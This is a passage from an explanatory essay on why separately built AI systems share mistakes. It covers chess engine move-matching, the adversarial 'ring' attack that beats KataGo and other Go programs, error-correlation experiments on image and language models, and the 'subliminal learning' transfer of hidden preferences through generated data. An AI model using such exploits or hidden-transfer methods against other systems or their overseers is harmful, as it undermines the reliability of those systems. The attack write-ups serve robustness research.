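The tight group that Laskos found in 2020 is much harder to see in a later test. FireFather's *sim03* lists the closest match for each of 36 engines, including Stockfish 15, on 2,000 positions. The top two engines, Stockfish 14.1 and its derivative ShashChess, matched on 64.7 percent of positions. Among engines from separate projects, Seer's closest match was 56.4 percent, Koivisto's 54.3, RubiChess's 53.1, Igel's 52.2 and Minic's 51.6. These are each engine's highest scores, so each engine's average match must have been lower.

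Hand-written engines in the same list had only slightly lower match rates with their closest matches. Komodo 13.02 reached 51.2 percent and Ethereal 11.50 reached 52.6 percent. Ethereal 13.07, which used a network, matched the hand-written Stockfish 10 more often than it matched any other engine in the test. If networks had made all engines play alike, its closest match should have been another engine with a network.

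Part of the difference from Laskos's results comes from the test itself. Stockfish 8 and Stockfish 11 matched on 63.2 percent of Laskos's positions. Stockfish 8's highest score with any engine in FireFather's test was 59.6 percent, so the two versions matched on no more than that there. The drop for Stockfish 12 and Leela was larger, from about 66 percent to at most 55.7 percent, though the two tests used different Leela versions. One possible reason for the lower scores among separate projects is that more developers were training their own networks by the time of FireFather's test, whereas several of the first NNUE engines had used networks made for Stockfish.

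Some of FireFather's lowest scores may come from technical faults rather than differences in play. Mayhem, Tucano and Fire-zero each matched even their most similar engine only 31 to 32 percent of the time. In the first weeks of Dailey's test, the engine Spark matched Komodo on less than 4 percent of positions because of a communication fault between the test program and the engine. Testers have to rule out such faults before treating a very low score as a sign of originality.

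Arasan 23.4 was another outlier, according to SCCT (2023), Canbaz's rating site. It used a network but matched the other engines on only about 42 percent of positions on average, and Canbaz called it one of the most original engines. Many of the engines he compared it with were derivatives of Stockfish, so the rest of his table is a poor sample of independent projects. He also found that Simex gives scores about seven percentage points higher than Sim03, for example 75 percent instead of 68. This difference is almost as large as the gap between hand-written engines and networks in Laskos's matrix, so comparing scores from the two programs could create a trend or hide one.

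### A test that could separate the causes

In the 2021 discussion of Schröder's scores, Grant proposed comparing five programs: Stockfish with its network, Stockfish without it, Ethereal with Stockfish's network, Ethereal with its own network, and Ethereal without one. Comparing Stockfish with the two network versions of Ethereal would show the effect of sharing a network, and the two versions without networks would provide a baseline. But the engines with networks would still be stronger than those without, and two projects are too few to say much about learning in general.

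A larger version would need three groups of engines from separate projects.

| Group | Evaluation | Source of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Terms chosen by each author | None, or separate data for tuning |
| Independent networks | Learned | Each engine's own games and scores |
| Networks with shared data | Learned | The same positions and scores |

Researchers would first have to make all the engines about equally strong, preferably by weakening the networks. They could make the networks smaller or stop their training early, until the networks scored about 50 percent against the hand-written engines with the same thinking time. They could instead give the hand-written engines more time, but under Hair's rule an engine 400 Elo points weaker would need 16 times as long, and the deeper search that allows can increase agreement by itself.

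If the independent networks agree with one another more often than the hand-written engines do, the difference would show the effect of learning. Any further increase among the networks with shared data would show the effect of the data. Testing full-strength versions of the same networks would then show how much playing strength adds to agreement. The independent networks would also need different training programs and designs, since similarities in these could otherwise cause the agreement. Researchers should run each engine on one core and test it twice to measure how often it repeats its own moves.

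Sorting the positions by their number of good moves would help. A long analysis by engines outside the three groups could separate positions with one clearly best move from those with several nearly equal ones. If engines with networks agreed unusually often even where several moves are nearly equal, they would have to share some preference that strength does not explain.

Enough suitable engines now exist to try this. Hartmann's list could supply both groups of networks, and the last hand-written versions of Stockfish, Komodo and Ethereal could form the third group. *SimpleChess 3.1.0* (Moore, 2026) describes SimpleChess, a recent candidate for the independent group. Sam Moore trained its first network on scores from his own hand-written evaluation and later ones on games the engine played against itself, without using Stockfish's or Leela's scores or any public dataset. He expects its mistakes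 to be its own and has invited others to find where it disagrees with other engines.

The same design would be harder to use in Go, where hand-written evaluations were so poor that researchers would have to weaken a modern network until it barely resembled the programs people use.

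## One weakness found in many Go programs

The move-matching tests in chess provide little evidence about shared mistakes, but there is a clearer example in Go. Strong programs from several developers treat large, ring-shaped groups of stones as safe when the opponent can capture them.

### How the trap works

The attacker first places a small group of stones in an area the program controls. The program surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties. The program could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost.

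*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes one such game against KataGo. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. Its opponent started the inner group on move 20 and began surrounding the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In most of these games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

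### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo's opponent in that game was an adversary, a program that Wang and colleagues had trained only to beat KataGo. They trained it much as AlphaZero was trained, with two changes. First, the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Second, when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

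A new adversary network would have lost every game to a full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version. Each time the adversary was winning often enough, they switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

The first adversary the researchers trained won by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early, ending the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that restricted passing, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version. They trained another adversary against KataGo with the rule in place, and it found the ring attack. Its training took about 14 percent of the computing power that had gone into KataGo.

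This second adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one pass of the search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at that setting is much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits for each move, which would take a fast home computer over an hour.

More search helped in some positions. KataGo had gone wrong in ten positions with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. All ten came from games against a less fully trained adversary. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the final adversary while using a million visits. It chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion visits.

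The adversary is otherwise a poor player. A Go novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on the KGS Go server it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a particular mistake rather than by playing better Go.

### Tests on other programs

Wang and colleagues then ran the same adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5 percent), again with the ring attack. With so few wins, the difference between the two programs could easily be due to chance. Both rates are low, but a 17-kyu player would normally have almost no chance against either program. The adversary also had the wrong model of its opponents, since it still used KataGo's network to predict their moves.

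People have done much better. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about his wins, rates him at about 6 dan amateur, which is very strong but not professional. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. According to the project's page *Human games*, he also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and 14 of 15 against a KataGo-based bot on KGS. He also beat that bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that handicap would almost never lose to anyone.

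Wang and colleagues report that other people have used the attack successfully against KataGo, ELF, Leela Zero, SAI and Fine Art. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds Golaxy to the list but describes no games against it, so the evidence for Golaxy is weaker.

The adversary's play was tuned to KataGo, so its win rate against another program shows only how well that attack works without being adapted. The other program might misjudge rings just as badly but choose different moves earlier in the game, so that the ring never forms or the adversary fails to finish the attack. A person who understands the idea can adapt to the opponent, so human wins show that a program has the weakness even if the adversary rarely beats it.

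Giving several programs the same ready-made position and comparing their scores is a more direct test, because nobody has to steer each program into the position first. Wu, who wrote KataGo, did this by hand. In the forum thread *Go has been un-solved*, he reported that Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent reconstruction of AlphaZero, all misjudged ring positions as badly as KataGo did. He thought differences in playing style might make the attack easier or harder to set up against a particular program. Wu gave no counts, but his test comes closest to measuring error diversity because every program had the same input.

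Leela Zero shares training games with ELF and code with SAI. But KataGo generated its own training games, so shared weights or game records cannot easily explain why it has the same weakness.

### Liberty counting

Wu suspected that the networks count liberties in a way that fails on rings. Since a convolutional layer connects only neighbouring points, a network can count a long group's liberties by passing running totals along the stones. If a total of three arrives at a stone from the east, and the stone has one liberty to the north, the network passes a total of four to the west.

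This works as long as the group doesn't loop back on itself. In a ring, the totals can go round and count the same liberties again, so a group that is nearly out of liberties appears to have plenty. KataGo's hand-written inputs only count up to three liberties, so the network has to compute larger numbers itself.

A better method of counting would use more of the network's capacity and would rarely be useful. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. Small rings around a single empty point are very common, and networks handle them well. He was more than 70 percent confident that the main cause was the combination of a convolutional design and too few examples.

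Two findings support the idea that the ring itself triggers the mistake. Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group remained surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals in pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. A few signals in layer 26 differed sharply, and the same signals changed when KataGo later trained on ring positions. Neither finding shows that the network is counting liberties twice.

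### A transformer with the same weakness

*Adversarial policies in Go* explains that convolutional networks were suspected because every program known to have the weakness used one. Tseng and colleagues tested this suspicion by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images, which does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour.

Researchers replaced the main body of KataGo's network but kept its inputs, outputs, search and general training procedure. The new program trained only on its own games. They estimated that with 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

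The transformer had the weakness too. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5 percent of its games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the transformer, and the new version won 78 percent of games even when the transformer had 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary won far more often mainly because it had adapted to its opponent. Pelrine also beat the transformer and found it easier to attack than the newer KataGo networks.

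The researchers also built a ring position on an 11×11 board in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's chance fell to 1.7 percent, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly.

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with the same settings. It was vulnerable to the original adversary and the one retrained against the transformer. It became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so convolutions may make the problem slightly worse, but the weakness also occurs without them.

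A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, had suspected that convolutions caused the weakness. He conceded that this was apparently wrong but still had some doubt, because the attack on the transformer looked different from the one on KataGo. That difference may mean little, since an adversary needs only one version of the attack that works.

### Is self-play responsible?

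Because convolutions alone don't explain the weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely explanation. A program that plays only against itself always has an opponent with the same blind spot. If it misjudges an endangered ring as safe, its opponent doesn't attack the ring, and the mistake doesn't lose the game. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes the result as positions that would win against a similar AI but lose to people fairly new to Go.

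The transformer experiment cannot confirm that self-play causes the weakness, because it used a different kind of network but still trained it through self-play. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the cause might be deep learning more generally. A proper test would need equally strong networks trained without self-play.

ResTNet, a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers, comes closer to such a test. According to Tseng and colleagues, its developers trained it on existing games by people and convolutional programs, without having it play itself. It handled ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable. This is some evidence that a network can develop the weakness without learning from its own games, though ResTNet may have learned it from the convolutional programs' games.

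A shortage of examples alone may explain both cases. Wu says that notable rings come up only every few years in top professional play, so human games would not teach a network much about them either. Self-play could then make the weakness worse, because the network would never exploit its own mistake. People can work out from the rules of capture that a ring is in danger, without having seen many examples.

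The transformer design alone is therefore unlikely to make KataGo's 2026 transformers immune. But they have an advantage over the transformer Tseng and colleagues built, because KataGo's public training run has included ring positions since 2022.

### Training on ring positions

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 400 games against a new KataGo network that used search.

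But researchers could still train new adversaries. The table uses results from both teams to show how often these adversaries beat the KataGo networks they were trained against.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits (%) | At 65,536 visits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97 | Not reported |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47 | Not reported |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65 | 27 |
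| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75 | 56 |

The adversaries had different amounts and kinds of training, so the rise after May 2023 does not mean that KataGo became more vulnerable. The May 2024 network had also learned to resist the adversary from the row above, whose win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 percent. A new adversary overcame this defence by making the ring larger and more oblong.

Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive method on the 2022 network. They trained KataGo against an adversary, retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version beat every adversary it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with about a quarter as much computing power, still won 59 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist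 them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could practise against.

These attacks differed in the size and location of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person who can defend against one version can defend against nearly all of them, but KataGo had to learn each version almost separately. *Beyond the Board* calls KataGo's defences "still incomplete". Since the newer networks were harder to attack, much more training of this kind might eventually be enough.

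### Differences between versions of KataGo

Wang and colleagues concluded that each version of KataGo they tested has vulnerabilities of its own, even though programs from different developers share a weakness. They used several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages of training. The ring adversary that beat the 2022 network also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. The adversary that relied on early passing won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network but only about 22 percent against the quarter-way checkpoint.

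Some of these differences may come from how the checkpoints play rather than from what they misjudge. An expert on the team who studied a forerunner of the ring attack suspected that the earliest checkpoint was no better at detecting the trap than later ones, but made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, some of which happened to save its stones.

Tseng and colleagues found a similar pattern with an attack that does not use rings. Their "gift" adversary gets KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board stops it from recapturing. This adversary won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but none against the 2022 network, even at 4 visits. Yet Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the resulting positions. The adversary's win rates alone would have suggested that the older networks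 did not have the weakness.

How well an attack transfers also depends on the attack. The adversary from the ninth round of the intensive training won 36 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, despite never having trained against that network. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network won only about 5 percent of games against the intensively trained network. The two KataGo networks would therefore look fairly similar or very different depending on which adversary was used to compare them.

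### Ladders and the flying dagger

Misreading ladders is an older example of a failure that many networks share. Wang and colleagues, drawing on discussions with Wu, report that a wide range of Go programs have trouble telling whether a ladder will work. The problem is worst early in training and with little search, but it can persist even when a program examines thousands of continuations.

KataGo largely avoids the problem with ladders because Wu wrote code by hand to handle them. He could do this because ladders are well known and follow a simple pattern. Nobody had consistently exploited the ring weakness before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary. A programmer could easily give the network an exact count of every group's liberties, but neither team tested whether that would help. It might not be enough, since a ring's safety also depends on whether it can capture the stones around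 it.

The transformer program lost one of its two games against the professional Ryan Li after a mistake in the flying dagger, the corner opening that early versions of KataGo had also played badly. Tseng and colleagues did not have the positions that Wu had added to KataGo's training to correct this. So their program seems to have developed the same weakness independently, with a different network design and its own training games, though the evidence is only one game.

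### The missing test of older programs

All the programs known to misjudge rings use neural networks. To tell whether learning made them share this weakness, researchers would also need to know how older programs judge the same positions. Wang and colleagues mention GNU Go and Pachi, but only to estimate how strong another program was.

Older programs may do better on this point. GNU Go counts liberties with ordinary code, so it should not count one twice. A program that relies on playouts continues the game under the actual rules, so the ring comes off the board if its last liberty is filled. But both kinds of program are much weaker than KataGo and could misjudge the positions for other reasons.

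Researchers could control for the difference in strength by using pairs of positions like the pair on the 11×11 board. Each program would score a position with a complete ring and another with one stone changed to break the ring, without changing who is winning. A weak program might misjudge both positions, but its score should not change much between them unless the ring itself causes an error. If GNU Go and Pachi's scores changed as sharply as KataGo's, rings would be hard for Go programs in general. If their scores stayed about the same, the weakness would be good evidence that learning led separate developers to the same mistake. Pachi would be especially useful because it uses Monte Carlo tree search, as KataGo does, but can judge positions by playouts instead of a network.

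## Controlled experiments on why learned systems agree

The Go programs that share a weakness also have similar networks, training procedures and training games, and any of these could be responsible. Experiments that change one of these at a time can help separate their effects.

Learned systems might agree because they are all approaching the correct answers, because they learned from the same data, or because they share a network design and training procedure. They might also agree because some items are so hard that any method would get them wrong. Most experiments on these explanations use image classifiers or fairly small language models, because training a large system many times is expensive.

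### Are some images hard for every method?

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they saw the images. After the first few passes through the data, most images were classified correctly by nearly all the copies or by almost none. If the copies had learned independently, then when each classified half the images correctly, about half the copies would have been right on a typical image.

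To compare designs, the researchers scored each image by the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over the whole of training. If every network learned an image a quarter of the way through and never forgot it, its score would be about 0.75. Two designs that learn images in the same order will have highly correlated scores.

| Systems compared | Images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
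| Two groups of ResNet-50 copies | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| A small convolutional network and AdaBoost | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 |
| The same, with AdaBoost using another network's features | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 |

AdaBoost is an older learning method that adds simple classifiers one at a time, each concentrating on the examples the earlier ones got wrong. If the networks shared an order only because some images are harder than others, AdaBoost should have learned the images in much the same order. The correlation between its order and theirs was low, but this may have been because AdaBoost was far less accurate. When the researchers gave it features from a trained network instead of raw pixels, it became much more accurate, but the correlation fell almost to zero.

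The networks' recipe was not enough to produce a shared order either, which appeared only when the data had real regularities to learn. When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, the networks memorised the images in different orders. Networks that learned to separate points from two overlapping clouds also seemed to do so in independent orders. But groups of networks trained on separate random parts of one dataset still learned a common set of test images in almost the same order. Two developers could therefore collect entirely different photographs from the same kind of source and still get networks with similar strengths.

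Comparing networks with people is another way to check whether shared errors come from hard images. Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency (kappa) averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops that its developers modelled on the primate visual system. The pictures that both networks misclassified were therefore mostly not the ones that people found hard. These pictures were artificial, but the gap between people and networks was also large for line drawings and ordinary photographs. It narrowed only for silhouettes, where the more accurate networks made more human-like errors.

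### Recipe and data in image classifiers

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, varied the models' design and training more widely. They compared a ResNet-50 with dozens of other classifiers, restricting the main comparison to those with 74 to 78 percent accuracy on ImageNet to limit the effect of differences in skill. For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one of the two classified correctly. If the errors were independent, about 36 percent of images would fall into this group. The last column of the table gives approximate kappas calculated from these counts.

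| Compared with ResNet-50 | What differs | Accuracy (%) | Only one right (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Starting weights | 76.2 | 8.5 | 0.76 |
| MobileNet-V2 | Design | 77.3 | 10.3 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | Design | 74.6 | 14.7 | 0.60 |
| SimCLR | Objective | 75.6 | 12.8 | 0.65 |
| CLIP-S, with a final layer trained on ImageNet | Data, objective and design | 75.7 | 16.9 | 0.54 |
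| CLIP-L, without ImageNet training | Data, objective and design | 76.6 | 21.4 | 0.40 |
| ALIGN, without ImageNet training | Data, objective and design | 75.5 | 23.0 | 0.37 |

The objective is the quantity that training is designed to improve. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label. SimCLR first learns to match two distorted copies of the same photograph, then learns the labels. CLIP and ALIGN learn to match pictures from the web with their captions, and can classify a photograph by choosing the class name that fits it best.

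Changing only the design or the objective reduced the overlap in errors, but kappa stayed at 0.60 or higher in these examples. The lowest values came from networks that learned from web captions. Those networks differed from ResNet-50 in design, objective and data, so their low values can't be attributed entirely to the data. Still, SimCLR, which has the same general type of objective as CLIP, made errors similar to ResNet-50's when it learned from ImageNet.

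The two CLIP networks are a better test of the effect of training data. They learned from the same captions with the same objective and were about equally accurate, but only CLIP-S had a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels. Its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.54, compared with 0.40 for CLIP-L. Training on the same labels therefore seems to make errors more alike, although the networks also differ in size. Training on a larger dataset of the same kind may not make errors much less alike. A transformer that had first trained on a bigger version of ImageNet differed from ResNet-50 on only 12.5 percent of images, less than the transformer in the table.

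Shared data therefore explains more of the agreement in these results than shared design does. But even ALIGN's errors overlapped with ResNet-50's well beyond chance, and some of this remaining overlap probably comes from blurry, ambiguous or mislabelled photographs.

### Language models that differ in one ingredient

Commercial language models are hard to compare in this way because their developers keep most details of how they build them secret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports strongly correlated forecasting errors in three companies' models. It suggests shared web text, similar training on human feedback and a shared transformer design as possible causes, but could not separate their effects. Researchers who train their own models can separate them.

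In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six copies each of three kinds of language model on the same text in the same order. Each model had 130 to 169 million weights. One kind was a transformer. The other two, Mamba and RWKV, process text in sequence and carry forward a running summary of it. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two models gave to test words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when their designs differed.

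Much of this agreement comes from simple statistics. Three of them together explained up to 98 percent of the variation in the models' predictions: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. Any design that learns to predict text will pick these up. Since every model in this comparison read the same text, the 0.93 figure doesn't show whether models trained on different text would agree as closely.

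A second study gives a less uniform picture. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five training runs of each of five sizes of Pythia, an open family of transformers. Within each size, the runs had the same design and training text but different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. The researchers measured how far two models' predictions differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

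Σ p · log(p / q)

where p and q are the probabilities the two models give to each possible next word. If one model gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, and the other gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19. Identical predictions give 0.

The models first became more alike between steps 16 and 256, as they all learned how common each word is. They moved apart again between steps 256 and 2,000, when they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike, but the smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started. Predictions were most stable for common words and function words such as "the", and least stable for rare words, where the models ended up further apart than before training.

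These results do not contradict Michaelov's, because the divergence captures differences in confidence that correlation can miss. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two models that predict from word frequencies alone could have almost perfectly correlated predictions even if one were much more confident than the other.

The models' predictions improved throughout training, including the phase when the models became less alike, so during that phase they must have been improving in different ways. This is a problem for the idea that systems agree because they are approaching the correct answers.

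Larger models seem to agree more. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures disagreement by how much better the combined predictions of several models are than those of the average member. Combining identical models gives no improvement. Across several families of open models and the researchers' own small models, disagreement fell in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. Models with ten times as many weights would therefore disagree 17 to 37 percent less.

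The error that remained after combining the models, which is the part they share, fell faster, by about 32 to 53 percent for the same increase in size. Larger models were therefore more alike overall, but a growing share of their remaining error was individual. The exact share depends on an uncertain estimate of how well a perfect model could predict the text. If the pattern holds, better models should agree more because they are more often right, but their remaining mistakes should overlap less. Disagreement was several times higher on some specialised text, such as chess games and computer-checked proofs, than on ordinary web pages.

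Models trained with the same recipe and data can make the same mistake despite random differences in training, though its severity varies. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines nine training runs of a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Three changed the seed, three changed only the order of the training data and three changed only the starting weights. At one stage of training, all nine did worse than guessing on a task where the model has to choose between two names, one of which the text has already repeated. Accuracy ranged from about 15 to 36 percent, and the models tended to favour the repeated name. When the researchers replaced the repetition with a different name, every run shifted towards the correct answer.

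### Do models converge on the same internal representation?

Systems might also become more alike internally. A network turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations of different networks are converging on one statistical model of the world, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

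They gave three reasons. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer possible solutions than one that does a few. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one. And networks tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. This is the correct-answers explanation applied to a network's internal workings. The argument covers systems that do many tasks, so it predicts little about a chess or Go engine.

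The numbers in two networks' representations don't correspond to each other, so researchers compare which inputs each network treats as similar. The main measure that Huh and colleagues used, mutual nearest neighbours, works as follows for a network that processes images and one that processes text:

1. Take a set of pictures with captions, and give the pictures to one network and the captions to the other.
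2. For each picture, find the ten other pictures with the closest representations.
3. For its caption, find the ten other captions with the closest representations.
4. Calculate the share of items that appear in both lists, and average it over the whole set.

If two of the ten neighbours match, that picture scores 0.2. Language models that predicted text better also matched the image networks better, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 pictures, unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so the best matches are far above chance, but most neighbours still differ. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations.

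The strongest criticism concerns another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs instead of only the nearest ones. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger networks can score higher without being more alike. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises the CKA score of even unrelated representations when there are few inputs. They also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the larger networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

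Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeating the whole calculation many times. They then rescaled the real score s:

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where τ is a threshold that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. A score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes about 0.17, and anything below the threshold becomes 0. Before the correction, the CKA score had a correlation of 0.86 with how good the language model was. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed about which items are neighbours but not about how far apart they are.

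Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that correcting for the choice of the best pair of layers can remove the trend in CKA, so they consider it an open question whether whole representations converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes it hard to conclude that only local structure converges.

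Even a clear result would not show whether the networks make the same mistakes. CLIP-S classified 63 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly when it matched them to class names, and 76 percent when researchers added a trained final layer. The representation of each photograph was the same both times, yet the outcome must have changed for at least 12 percent of them. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also compared CKA directly with error consistency, for ResNet-50 and six other networks, and found the two were not well correlated.

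*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights had the most similar representations on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches an answer. Untrained models with random weights scored as more alike than trained ones, so these measures partly detect the transformer design that the models share.

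### Models that learn from other models

Developers can also make systems alike by starting from the same partly trained model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with small models that predict text one character at a time. They trained a model for part of the way, made copies, and continued training each copy on the same remaining text in a different order. They then compared the disagreement among the copies with the disagreement among models trained separately from the start. The share of disagreement lost was approximately

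0.857 · (b / T)^0.445

where b is the amount of training before the split and T is the total. Sharing the first 10 percent of training removes about 31 percent of the disagreement, and sharing half removes about 63 percent. Sharing 90 percent would remove about 82 percent, although this goes beyond the range they tested. The early part of training thus has a disproportionate effect on how a model turns out.

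Many developers adapt a finished model with LoRA, a method that needs less compute because it trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the same experiment, pairs of LoRA models disagreed two to four times less than pairs that had split at the same point but had all their weights updated. Products that companies build by adapting the same open model with LoRA will therefore probably share most of its mistakes.

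A model can also inherit behaviour by training on another model's outputs. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before the training. The preference generally did not pass between models built on different base models, which suggests that the transfer depends on both models starting from the same weights.

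A model can learn another model's behaviour from outputs that directly concern the task, even if the two had different starting points. Stockfish's network learns from Leela's scores, but it has a different design and didn't start from Leela's weights. Hidden transfer like that in the owl experiment is therefore unlikely, and any mistakes Stockfish picks up from Leela probably come from the scores themselves.

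## Shared mistakes among language models from different developers

Outsiders cannot run the previous section's experiments on commercial models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they can give the finished models the same questions and compare their mistakes. Models from different developers choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would if they guessed at random. Researchers disagree about how much of this agreement is due to the models and how much is due to the questions.

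### Counting matching wrong answers

Error consistency, the kappa used so far, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they chose different wrong answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on only the questions both got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. If a question has three wrong options, random choices among them would match a third of the time. Across a set of questions, the chance rate is the average of 1 / (k − 1), where k is the number of options for each question.

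The answers came from two public collections. One is from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many commercial models on exam questions with four options. The other is from a Hugging Face leaderboard that tests open models, mostly on questions with ten options.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 0.33 | 0.13 |
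| Same wrong answer, observed average | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Pairs of models above chance | 97.5% | 100% |

This chance rate assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which they rarely are. Suppose every model that misses a question chooses among the three wrong options with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. Two models choosing independently would then match 54 percent of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), not far below the 60 percent in HELM. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, often, it seems, because one wrong option was tempting.

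*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that keeps each model's mix of wrong answers. In a small comparison on 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. But with only 12 shared wrong answers, the excess over the baseline was not statistically significant.

### Accuracy, developer and architecture

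Two of Meta's Llama models, one of the closest pairs in Kim and colleagues' data, gave the same wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions both got wrong. This is easy to explain, because one was built from a close relative of the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, matched on 99.9 percent, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Agreement that close suggests an undisclosed common origin, in which case counting developers would overstate the number of separate models.

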